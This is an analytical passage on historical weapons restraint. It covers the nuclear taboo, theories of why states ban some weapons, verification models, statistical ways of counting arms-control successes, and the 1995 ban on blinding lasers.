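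Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, studied four American wars in which leaders had no need to fear nuclear retaliation. Other practical reasons could still have kept them from using nuclear weapons, such as a shortage of bombs or the risk of a wider war. To distinguish these reasons from a taboo, she looked at how officials argued in private. If only practical considerations mattered, officials should have discussed targets, drawbacks and escalation. If there was a taboo, some should also have called nuclear use wrong in itself, or complained that other people's moral objections limited their options.

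She found little sign of a taboo in 1945. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, later wrote that the atomic bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other" explosive weapon. By the Korean War, officials were complaining about one. Minutes from March 1953 record President Eisenhower agreeing with Dulles that the "tabu" on atomic weapons "would have to be destroyed". Dulles admitted that world opinion made it impossible to use them at that time. These are probably the best documents for her case, because both men wanted more freedom to use the bomb and had no obvious reason to invent an obstacle when talking to their own advisers.

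Luck also mattered a good deal in the Korean case. In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a plan for a major attack on China, including atomic strikes, if peace talks failed. A few weeks later, China agreed to acceptable terms. Tannenwald claims only that the emerging taboo prevented a casual decision to use the bomb and so left time for the war to end.

By the Vietnam War, even discussing the use of nuclear weapons had become difficult. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, described several hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. In one, a nuclear explosion would propel conventional weapons or metal projectiles, so that the target suffered only conventional effects. The planners opposed it, and they were just as opposed to a version in which the explosion took place in the United States. Their objection must therefore have been to the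 nuclear explosion itself or to what it might lead to.

President Nixon seems to have had no such scruples. In 1969 his aides prepared Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that included possible nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after large protests against the war. Tannenwald thinks the taboo constrained him indirectly, because he expected other people's opposition to hurt him politically if he broke it. In the 1991 Gulf War, President Bush decided in advance not to use nuclear weapons, even in response to an Iraqi chemical attack. This is a weaker test because he had ample conventional forces. Tannenwald replies that leaders treated conventional weapons as the obvious first choice only because they already saw nuclear ones as worse.

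The political scientist Scott Sagan offers a simpler explanation, which Tannenwald discusses in her 2005 article. Leaders may have held back out of prudence, because they did not want to set a precedent that others would follow. Prudence could explain the reaction to Cohen's designs equally well. Tannenwald answers that leaders spoke of an obligation. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense under Kennedy and Johnson, said that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would have been neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable. But he said this at a conference in 1997, when a moral explanation also made him look good. The complaints of 1953 are harder to dismiss, though they show leaders weighing the consequences of other people's moral beliefs rather than sharing them.

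Surveys suggest that the public's aversion to using nuclear weapons is real but limited. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found only a weak aversion among Americans, whose views depended mostly on military usefulness. In experiments in the United States and India reported by Lawfare, between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use against targets that had no nuclear weapons. However, *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) asked 1,046 Americans about strikes that varied randomly in civilian casualties, effectiveness and weapon type. Casualties mattered most, but nuclear weapons were the least popular type even with casualties and effectiveness held constant. Respondents often preferred a deadlier or less effective strike if it used a more acceptable weapon.

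These results are compatible, because people can dislike nuclear weapons as such and still support using them if the military advantage seems large enough. The norm also doesn't seem to have collapsed under recent threats. Russian opinion on nuclear use against NATO stayed stable after the invasion of Ukraine, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*. But *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports experiments based on a hypothetical war with Iran, warns against assuming that leaders in a deep crisis will avoid nuclear weapons.

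None of this rules out luck. Tannenwald suggests that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all. Early luck may also have made later years safer, because each crisis that ended without nuclear use strengthened the expectation that the next one would too. A single use could reverse this, because every government would see it and some might take it as permission.

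### Did anyone want these technologies?

The main objection to the restraint view is that many of its cases are simply failed technologies. Cost and safety concerns, for example, ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. If people turn down only what is expensive or doesn't work, a list of 160 cases gives little reason to expect restraint over something cheap and effective.

Supporters of the restraint view can accept this for the aircraft but reply that a technology's usefulness depends partly on earlier restraint. Nuclear power stayed expensive partly because countries built fewer plants. During the Korean War, the Joint Chiefs argued that there were few good targets for atomic weapons. A Johns Hopkins research group found many large targets in 1951, but also that American forces were badly prepared to hit them. Tannenwald traces some of that unpreparedness to Truman's reluctance, after Hiroshima,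 to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon.

This reply doesn't work in every case, and a supporter who used it freely could explain away any evidence that a technology was useless. It is most convincing where the objections came before the disappointing results. The Hague delegates banned gas shells before anyone had made one, so they can't have been discarding a weapon that had already failed. But they thought the ban unimportant, so they can't have been much tempted by the weapon either.

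## The view that states give up only what they do not need

Supporters of the usefulness view think most successful restraint resembles the Hague agreement of 1899 to ban gas shells that the delegates hardly wanted. M. W. Royse made an early version of this argument in a 1928 study of air bombing and the law. He noted that the Hague delegates had condemned expanding bullets and "perfectly useless free balloons" but left high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes alone. He concluded that, in general, the more effective a weapon is, the less states restrict it. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, similarly doubts that hostile states today will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals.

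The best evidence for this view comes from weapons whose usefulness changed while the moral objections to them stayed much the same. In 1899 states banned the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) reports that when the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it. Aeroplanes made bombing from the air much more practical but no less cruel. States became far less willing to ban it once they had aeroplanes, as the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observes in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015).

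Japan's need for guns disappeared and later returned. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns in the invasion of Korea in 1592. After Tokugawa Ieyasu ended the country's civil wars, the government cut production to at most about 300 guns a year, and Japan did largely without them for 250 years. Scharre and Lamberth count this among the most successful weapons restrictions ever and partly credit the samurai's attachment to swords. But Japan also had little fighting to do. In 1853 an American fleet arrived with 64-pound cannon. Japan's coastal guns were two centuries old and fired shot of six to eight pounds. The Tokugawa government fell in 1867, and its successor quickly built a modern military.

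### What makes a weapon easy to ban

Watts and Crootof each drew up a list of factors from past attempts to regulate weapons, and Scharre and Lamberth built on both lists.

| | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effectiveness | Ineffectiveness; other means to the same end | Military value |
| Harm | Medical compatibility; disruptiveness | Needless suffering; indiscriminate effects | Perceived horribleness |
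| History | Novelty; deployment | Earlier regulation | Success of earlier agreements |
| Public opinion | Notoriety | Public concern and campaigning | |
| Terms | | Clear, narrow prohibition | Clarity; ability to comply; verification |
| Participants | | Commitment by enough states | Number of states needed |

Watts thinks effectiveness probably matters most, and he divides it into access and dominance. A weapon gives access if it reaches enemies whom other weapons can't. Flame weapons, for example, can reach soldiers inside fortifications. Despite long campaigns against flame weapons, states have agreed only to limit their use near civilians. A weapon gives dominance if it can win wars, as nuclear weapons did against Japan.

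His other factors are less decisive. Armies are reluctant to part with weapons they have deployed widely, while attempts to ban new weapons have had mixed results. States rarely ban weapons whose wounds field hospitals know how to treat, but they readily banned fragments that X-rays can't detect. Powerful states often try to suppress weapons that would upset the existing order, but usually fail. Notoriety, meaning public disapproval, makes regulation more likely.

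Crootof found that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and had no substitute. A state that can temporarily dazzle enemy troops loses little by renouncing lasers that permanently blind them. So the usefulness view is most plausible if "useful" means better than the best permitted alternative. Crootof still thinks effective weapons can sometimes be banned, and she names chemical weapons and perhaps landmines as exceptions to the pattern.

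Scharre and Lamberth sort the factors behind restraint into its desirability and its feasibility. Desirability is the balance between a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armies can obey it, whether each side can check on the other, and how many states must take part. Restraint is most likely when both are high. On this account, nuclear weapons survive despite being more horrible than gas because they are so much more valuable. This is a milder claim than Royse's, because it allows that a weapon with real military value can still be banned if states find it horrible enough.

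### Simple bans and fear of reprisal

Scharre and Lamberth also found that total bans on a weapon generally last longer than rules that forbid only some uses. A total ban on gas is easy to understand, and any use of gas breaks it. A rule that allows bombing military targets but not cities is much easier to break by accident. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) describes how German bombers went off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and both sides abandoned the restraint they had shown until then.

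Complicated rules can work in easier conditions. American and Soviet arms treaties were detailed, but they involved only two parties and covered what each side built in peacetime. The landmine treaty looks like a total ban because its drafters put the exceptions into the definition of a mine.

Usefulness may explain part of this pattern too. States could agree to forbid gas entirely because they could fight without it, but few would have considered giving up aircraft. If states completely ban only what they can spare, total bans will succeed more often than partial ones even if their simplicity makes no difference. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on military aircraft or submarines might have succeeded where rules on their use failed. Supporters of the usefulness view would doubt that any major power would have signed one.

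Lamberth and Scharre argue that fear of retaliation does much more than law to keep armies to a rule once war has begun. They cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. He found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too, although democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying. Treaties helped mainly by letting each side know what the other would accept. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound by the Geneva Protocol's ban on gas if an enemy broke it. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas on an enormous scale but never used it against a power that could retaliate with gas.

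This fits the usefulness view if a weapon's usefulness depends partly on the enemy's response. Gas that slows an enemy's advance is much less useful if the enemy's gas slows yours just as much. But retaliation can't explain why American forces didn't gas Japanese troops in caves, or why nuclear states have not used nuclear weapons against enemies who had none. Lamberth and Scharre accept the nuclear taboo as a rare exception.

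### Why inspection is hard to accept

Rivals can have a reason to limit even useful weapons, because if both stop arming, they can keep the same balance of power for less money. Yet they seldom do so. Each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because of what else the inspectors would see.

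In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is worth *G* more to the cheater than being caught and punished. *S* is the largest reward the other state can offer for keeping the deal, and *τ* is the chance that it detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, cheating doesn't pay if

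[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The right side is what the cheater expects to gain, and the left side is what it expects to lose. It loses the reward if it succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the other state catches it first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs 1 and has a 5% chance of success, that new weapons are worth 100, and that the reward is worth 20. The cheater then expects to gain 4, and a 16% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the weapons are worth 200, the chance of detection has to be at least 42%.

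A more useful weapon requires better monitoring, but its usefulness doesn't rule out a deal. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This seriously weakens the simple claim that states give up only what they don't need.

Real inspectors see more than that. They may learn where a base is vulnerable or how few shells an army has left. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off. In the model, states reach no agreement when no level of access meets both conditions, and they agree without inspections when spies and satellites can reveal enough from outside.

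Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, but not armies or air forces. France wanted inspections for those, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a service that hid weapons programmes and also guarded him, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. In captured recordings of their meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

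The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. It is the best case for the idea that states can give up useful weapons if they can check on each other safely. Talks in the early 1980s failed after the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, which American officials later decided they couldn't accept at their own sites. Later talks settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor that could recognize a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Inspection had become less risky, while the missiles were as useful as before. Someone who thinks states give up only what they do not need could reply that both sides kept long-range missiles able to hit many of the same targets.

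The political uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can also make an agreement possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of a 2026 book by Vaynman.

### Telling weapons from civilian goods

Inspection is harder still when a weapon looks like something civilian. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology is dual use to some degree, so dual use alone can't explain why some agreements fail. They argue that states need closer inspection to detect cheating when the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, and that close inspection reveals more secrets when armed forces and the economy use the technology widely.

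| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with little or no inspection: battleships |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements with intrusive inspection: nuclear fuel plants | "Dead zone", where agreements fail: cyber weapons, drones |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time. Satellites were specialized at first, and their purposes were fairly easy to identify. By the 1970s they had many more uses, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the United States couldn't find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. These failures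 are hard to explain by military advantage alone, because both governments recognized that an arms race in space could make war more likely.

Long-range missiles, by contrast, became easier to limit. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but agreed on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe reply that satellites could already find the Soviet launch sites in 1962, but that missiles and civilian space rockets then shared boosters and launch pads. Once the missiles went into underground silos, analysts could tell them from space rockets. Both changes probably helped, and we can't tell from one case which mattered more.

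The Biological Weapons Convention is the awkward case for Vaynman and Volpe, because they place biotechnology in the dead zone from 1953 onwards. They count the treaty as support for their theory because its verification problems left it badly flawed. That is a fair criticism of the treaty, but states did sign it.

### The danger of arguing in a circle

The usefulness view is hard to test because scholars disagree about whether a given weapon is useful. Watts writes that chemical weapons never seemed to offer enough advantage to count as effective. Crootof thinks they have proved useful in many situations. Scharre and Lamberth note that the threat of gas alone forces an enemy to fight in masks, which restrict sight and breathing and spoil soldiers' aim. All of them agree that most states have stopped using gas in war. But if someone calls gas useless because states gave it up, the usefulness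 view becomes true by definition. It is tempting to reason this way when the outcome is already known, though Watts does have independent reasons, such as the tendency of gas to blow back on the side that released it.

Horribleness can be misused as an explanation in the same way. If gas is banned and nuclear weapons aren't, one can always say that horror outweighed value only for gas. Unless horror and value can be measured in advance, this explanation fits any outcome.

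A better measure would be the advantage that potential users expected from the weapon before anyone gave it up, compared with the best permitted alternative and after allowing for the enemy's response. Evidence of this includes budgets, field trials, war plans and private requests for permission to use the weapon. Coe and Vaynman similarly judge the temptation to cheat from what policymakers thought at the time.

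Such records can mislead too. Departments may oversell their own weapons, as the gas-warfare departments did, and a stigma can discourage officers from testing a weapon. It helps to compare several kinds of evidence, including what states outside the agreement bought and used. If planners badly wanted a weapon, had no good substitute and feared no retaliation, and their government still gave it up, that would be strong evidence against the usefulness view.

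Forecasts also avoid this circular reasoning, because forecasters don't yet know the outcome. In 2015 Crootof predicted that states were unlikely to agree on a successful ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Only one of the eight factors she considered, campaigning by civil society, clearly favoured a ban. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought a treaty unlikely in the near future, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be.

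## How the record should be counted

Anyone who claims that people abuse "most" powerful technologies needs a list of them to count. The most useful existing list is an appendix to Scharre and Lamberth's survey of arms control. Its 44 entries range from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives. It describes the outcomes in short phrases such as "successful", "short lived" or "generally successful, with some exceptions".

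### Forty-four attempts at control

A count requires a rule for sorting those phrases. One simple rule is this:

- **Success:** anything Scharre and Lamberth call successful, even if they add "generally" or "largely".
- **Failure:** anything they call failed, unsuccessful, short lived or collapsed, including two treaties that worked during the Cold War and collapsed later.
- **Mixed:** anything they call mixed or credit with "some success", and an 1868 ban on small exploding bullets that technology overtook but states "adhered to in spirit".
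- **Unknown:** three ancient prohibitions whose effect nobody knows.

This gives 24 successes, 12 failures, 5 mixed results and 3 unknowns. Attempts at control succeeded in 24 of the 41 cases with known outcomes, or 59%.

Other rules are just as defensible. If only the 16 successes not qualified by "generally" or "largely" count, the share is 39%. If the mixed results and the two Cold War treaties also count as successes, the share rises to 76%. Most of the difference depends on how many violators a ban can have and still count as a success.

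The ratings also set no fixed period for judging whether a restriction succeeded. Japan's restrictions on guns ended in 1867, but they count as a success because they lasted about 250 years. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which lasted from 1987 to 2019, counts as a collapse.

### What has changed since 2022

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2026) noted in *Statement by the Secretary-General on the occasion of the expiration* that the two countries had no binding limits on these arsenals for the first time in more than half a century. Some restraint may have outlived the treaty. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that six days after the expiration, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia was still observing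 the limits and would continue as long as the United States did.

In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no timetable.

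Scharre and Lamberth rated the limits on nuclear arsenals a success. They counted other nuclear treaties as failures once those collapsed, so these limits should now count as a failure too, though that is a little harsh if both countries are still keeping to them.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty has also weakened. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty doesn't allow, and the other parties rejected the move.

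The withdrawals were legal, and leaving the treaty is not itself a use of mines. Ukraine's conduct is a clearer breach. Scharre and Lamberth cited a June 2022 Human Rights Watch report that found no credible information that Ukrainian government forces had used the banned mines. But ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) describes the annual monitoring report, which found that Ukraine had been using them. The treaty still binds 162 countries, only two fewer than in 2022, so "mixed" seems a fairer rating now than "failed".

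These exits are good evidence for the usefulness view. Mines were as cruel in 2025 as in 1997, but Russia's neighbours had come to think they needed them. Scharre and Lamberth suggested in 2022 that many states had joined the treaty after the Cold War because they felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using.

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions treaty. According to the ICRC, the Geneva-based Red Cross organization, no state had ever before withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty. But the Cluster Munition Coalition (2026), which campaigns for the ban, has confirmed no use by any of the 112 remaining parties since they joined. During the period its report covers, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the treaty, used cluster munitions. The coalition recorded at least 1,063 casualties from these weapons in 2025, more than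 in almost any earlier year.

The treaty's success can be judged by its members' conduct or by all use of the weapon, including by non-members. Crootof, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, thinks it is hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. Scharre and Lamberth rated the treaty more favorably, and they already knew about use by non-members in 2022, so their rating doesn't need to change.

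With those two changes, the count is 22 successes, 13 failures, 6 mixed results and 3 unknowns. The share of successes falls from 59% to 54%.

### What the list leaves out

Scharre and Lamberth listed attempts at control, but many powerful technologies never prompted one. They call arms control the exception, because states usually compete in military technology without any agreement. Their list therefore omits weapons that armies adopted and abused without anyone proposing a limit, as well as weapons that a ministry considered and quietly dropped.

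The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is missing because there was no agreement on atomic weapons to break in 1945. But six entries concern nuclear weapons directly: testing, nuclear-free zones, the spread of weapons to new states, weapons on the seabed, the size of arsenals, and neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation. All six were successes in the 2022 ratings, so nuclear weapons added no failures to the count even though they had destroyed two cities.

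A successful ban can also follow terrible abuse. Scharre and Lamberth qualify eight successes with "generally" or "largely," and each covers at least one weapon that armies had already used in war. States made the Geneva Protocol after the gas attacks of the First World War, and they banned landmines after decades of laying them. The list is therefore better evidence about whether states can stop abusing a weapon than about whether they will abuse one in the first place.

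Four of the successes were easy. Two come from the same 1967 treaty, which banned weapons on the moon and weapons of mass destruction in space. The other two cover Antarctica and the seabed. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that bans on taking war into new places have succeeded only where the line was clear and the military value low. Without these four entries, the updated share of successes is 18 of 37, or 49%. A strict critic would also remove the sawback bayonet because it was not a powerful technology.

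Failed negotiations are harder to count. The list includes, as a failure, a proposed submarine ban that states never ratified, but it omits many other proposals that came to nothing. Anti-satellite weapons can be counted either way. Scharre and Lamberth count them as a success because the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly held back from deploying them in the 1970s and 1980s. Vaynman and Volpe looked at much the same period and counted three failed attempts to reach an agreement. Both descriptions are accurate, but a forecast about abuse should depend more on what the superpowers did with the weapons than on whether they signed an agreement.

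### From a list to a forecast

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to turn a list into a forecast, the rule of succession. If something happened in *s* of *n* past cases, the estimated chance that it happens in the next case is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule amounts to adding two imaginary cases to the list, one of each kind, so that a short unbroken run never produces certainty. It assumes that every share from 0% to 100% was equally likely before anyone looked at the evidence, and that the cases are alike enough for their order not to matter.

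Suppose a list contains only poison gas, the bombing of cities and submarine attacks on merchant ships. People abused all three, so the estimated chance of abuse next time is 4/5, or 80%. Adding blinding lasers, neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons, which Scharre and Lamberth count as successful restraint, lowers the estimate to 4/8, or 50%. The updated list of arms control attempts has 13 clear failures and 22 clear successes, so the estimated chance that the next attempt fails is 14/37, or 38%.

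The formula contributes little to these differences. In the longest list it changes the raw share of failures by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the disagreement is about which cases belong on the list. The 38% also measures something slightly different from abuse, since an attempt at control can fail without anyone abusing the weapon.

Laplace's assumptions are surprisingly unkind to the claim that people *always* abuse powerful technologies. If people abused all *n* technologies so far, the chance that they abuse every one of the next *m* is

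(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Suppose all 20 technologies on record were abused. If we assume beforehand that every possible share of technologies being abused is equally likely, the chance that the next one will be abused is 95%. The chance that all of the next 20 will be abused is 51%, and for all of the next 200 it is under 10%. Someone who already suspects that a law of history makes abuse inevitable can reject that assumption. Each new abuse would then strengthen her belief in the law, but a single clear case of restraint would refute it.

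### What people forget and what states hide

Memory can badly distort a list of cases. Suppose people abused 50 of 100 powerful technologies, and historians remember 90% of the abused ones but only 20% of the others. They will remember 45 cases of abuse and 10 of restraint, so abuse will make up 82% of the remembered cases. If people had abused only 25 of the 100, abuse would still make up 60%.

The same arithmetic also works backwards. If people remember abuse 4.5 times as often as restraint, the ratio of abuse to restraint looks 4.5 times as high as it is. If 95% of the remembered cases are abuses, a ratio of 19 to 1, the true ratio is about 4.2 to 1, and people abused about 81% of the technologies. Correcting for a memory bias of this size would therefore shrink a very large majority of abuses but still leave a majority. The 90% and 20% used to get 4.5 are invented, and nobody has measured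 the real figures.

Historians might estimate how many cases of restraint they have missed by adapting a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. Ecologists mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose two historians, working separately, found 40 and 30 cases of restraint, with 12 on both lists. The estimated total would be 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100, of which they would have found 58. The estimate would be too low, though, because well-known cases would tend to appear on both lists and neither historian could find a refusal that left no record.

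Secrecy distorts the record in the other direction, because governments hide their violations. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such weapons, and anyone who counted treaties in the 1970s would have missed the violation.

Many agreements make such cheating easy to miss. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. At the top level, an independent body checks what states do. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with each other. The fourth and largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent checks in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

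A lack of reported abuse is weak evidence that none occurred when abuse is hard to detect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some party to a treaty is cheating. If outsiders would detect cheating half the time, hearing nothing lowers that chance to 33%. If they would detect it only one time in ten, it falls only to 47%.

The 40% figure may sound worse than it is, however. Scharre and Lamberth point out that neither the Geneva Protocol nor the 1899 ban on expanding bullets has formal verification. Both forbid use in war, and a gas attack leaves casualties whom doctors can examine. A stockpile or research programme is much easier to hide, but a secret stockpile, though it breaks a treaty, isn't an abuse until somebody uses it. Secrecy therefore casts more doubt on claims that states never built a weapon than on claims that they never used it on a large scale. Small covert uses can still go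 undetected, and a government that poisons one dissident may never be caught.

The two biases affect different cases, so they don't simply cancel out. Most of the forgotten cases are weapons that nobody built, while secrecy mostly hides violations by states that promised restraint. A historian who corrected for both could end up with a longer list of cases but much the same share of abuse.

### How much a clean record proves

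States agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, 31 years ago. Suppose nobody has violated the ban, and that the chance *p* of a first violation was the same each year. The chance of 31 years without a violation is then (1 − *p*)^31. If *p* were 9.2%, that chance would be 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the record shows only that the yearly risk is below about 9%.

A 9% risk every year would make a violation within a decade more likely than not. The true risk is probably lower. After 31 years with no violations, Laplace's rule gives a 1/33, or 3%, chance of one next year. But the same rule gives only a 32/63, or 51%, chance of another 31 years without one. The ban would have to last about 300 years without a violation, longer than Japan's restrictions on guns, to bring the upper limit on the yearly risk down to 1%.

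Counting years may also make the ban look more effective than it is, because a year without use is not evidence of restraint if no army had a reason to blind anybody. Suppose armies had a strong reason to use the lasers on only five occasions and held back each time. The same method then shows only that the risk on each occasion is below about 45%. Someone who wants to know what will happen in the next serious war needs the risk when armies are tempted, and there is much less evidence about that.

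Counting every state separately instead would give far more clean years and a much lower risk per state. As with the nuclear record, this works only if states decide independently. It would also give a country with no army as much weight as one with a large laser programme.

### Choosing the reference class

All these calculations assume a decision about which cases belong together. Philosophers call the difficulty of making that decision the reference class problem. An insurer estimating the chance that a 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80 could look up the figures for 50-year-olds, smokers or runners. Each would give a different answer, and none would be a mistake, because the man belongs to all three classes.

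In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that versions of the problem arise in the main rival theories of probability, not only in those that define probability as a frequency. He proposed treating probabilities as conditional from the start. The man has one chance of reaching 80 given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and there need be no single chance behind them. This removes the apparent contradiction, but the insurer still has to choose which conditions to use when setting a price.

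Scharre and Lamberth's list shows how much the answers can differ. The shares below leave out the three unknown outcomes and use the same rule for success as before.

| Entries included | Successes, 2022 ratings | Successes, updated to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 24 (59%) | 22 (54%) |
| 12 from 1868 to 1936 | 4 (33%) | 4 (33%) |
| 25 from 1959 onwards | 18 (72%) | 16 (64%) |
| 10 meant only to prevent needless suffering | 7 (70%) | 7 (70%) |
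| 8 meant only to reduce civilian casualties | 2 (25%) | 1 (13%) |

A new treaty to protect civilians would belong with the agreements since 1959, which mostly succeeded, and also with the agreements to reduce civilian casualties, which mostly didn't. The narrowest class that fits is too small to give a reliable success rate. Only four entries since 1959 were meant solely to reduce civilian casualties, and one of those succeeded, so changing a single rating would move the rate by 25 percentage points.

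The record since 1959 may be better partly because newer limits have had less time to fail. The great powers first limited the size of their navies in 1922, and an observer ten years later might well have called the limits a success, but they collapsed within another decade. Some of today's successes will probably fail too, as New START did.

A good reference class would group cases by whatever makes restraint last. If that is low military value, the bans on blinding lasers and on weapons on the moon belong together, and neither is much guide to whether restraint would last for a weapon that armies badly want. If it is moral revulsion, blinding lasers belong with poison gas. Counting cases can't settle which grouping is right, because that depends on why states held back in each case.

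## Blinding lasers

Blinding laser weapons already existed when diplomats met in Vienna in September 1995 to negotiate a ban on them. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina, which makes a laser beam about 100,000 times more intense. A strong enough pulse burns the retina or bursts its blood vessels, and doctors can't repair the damage. Whether the ban was real restraint depends on how useful these weapons were and how much anyone wanted them.

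### What armies had by 1995

Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that the United States had spent, by some estimates, more than $400 million on laser weapons and had at least five models in prototype. The Army sent two of them, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War in 1991 but never used them. The model closest to production was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted on a rifle and could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet away. On 31 August 1995 the government approved a contract for the first fifty of about 2,500 planned. The Army described the LCMS as a weapon against sights and sensors, but a laser passes through binoculars without damaging them, and the lenses concentrate it on the user's eye.

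The Chinese company Norinco was more open about the purpose of its ZM-87. At an arms fair in the Philippines that spring, it advertised the device as able "to injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The ZM-87 weighed 73 pounds with its tripod and could reportedly injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres.

Some armies may already have blinded people with lasers. Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* describes a 1987 CIA report that accused the Soviet Union of deliberately blinding people with lasers at least twice. American military intelligence also thought lasers had probably injured soldiers' eyes in the Iran–Iraq War, possibly because tank crews aimed their range-finders at people.

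### From indifference to a treaty

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973 and tried again with Switzerland in 1986. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, her account of the negotiations, the Red Cross lawyer Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction.

US Army lawyers concluded in 1988 that blinding soldiers with lasers was lawful. In their opinion, reprinted in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law*, they pointed out that shells, bullets and mines also blind people and, unlike lasers, often kill them. They also thought a ban would be inconsistent, because a range-finder aimed at a tank could still lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, while aiming a laser at a soldier walking ten metres away would be illegal.

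Between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross held four meetings of experts to examine such arguments. Laser specialists and eye doctors studied what the weapons would do, and surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries. Most wounded soldiers recover without a long-term disability, but a blinding laser would usually disable its victim for life. At the last meeting, officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law prohibited the weapons, but most participants wanted a new treaty.

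Governments remained mostly indifferent until the weapons were about to go on sale. At preparatory talks in January 1995, 25 countries supported a treaty and only the United States opposed having one at all. In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser programmes. The report and the press coverage helped prompt a high-level Pentagon review, and in July 51 members of Congress urged the Defense Secretary, William Perry, to prohibit deliberate blinding.

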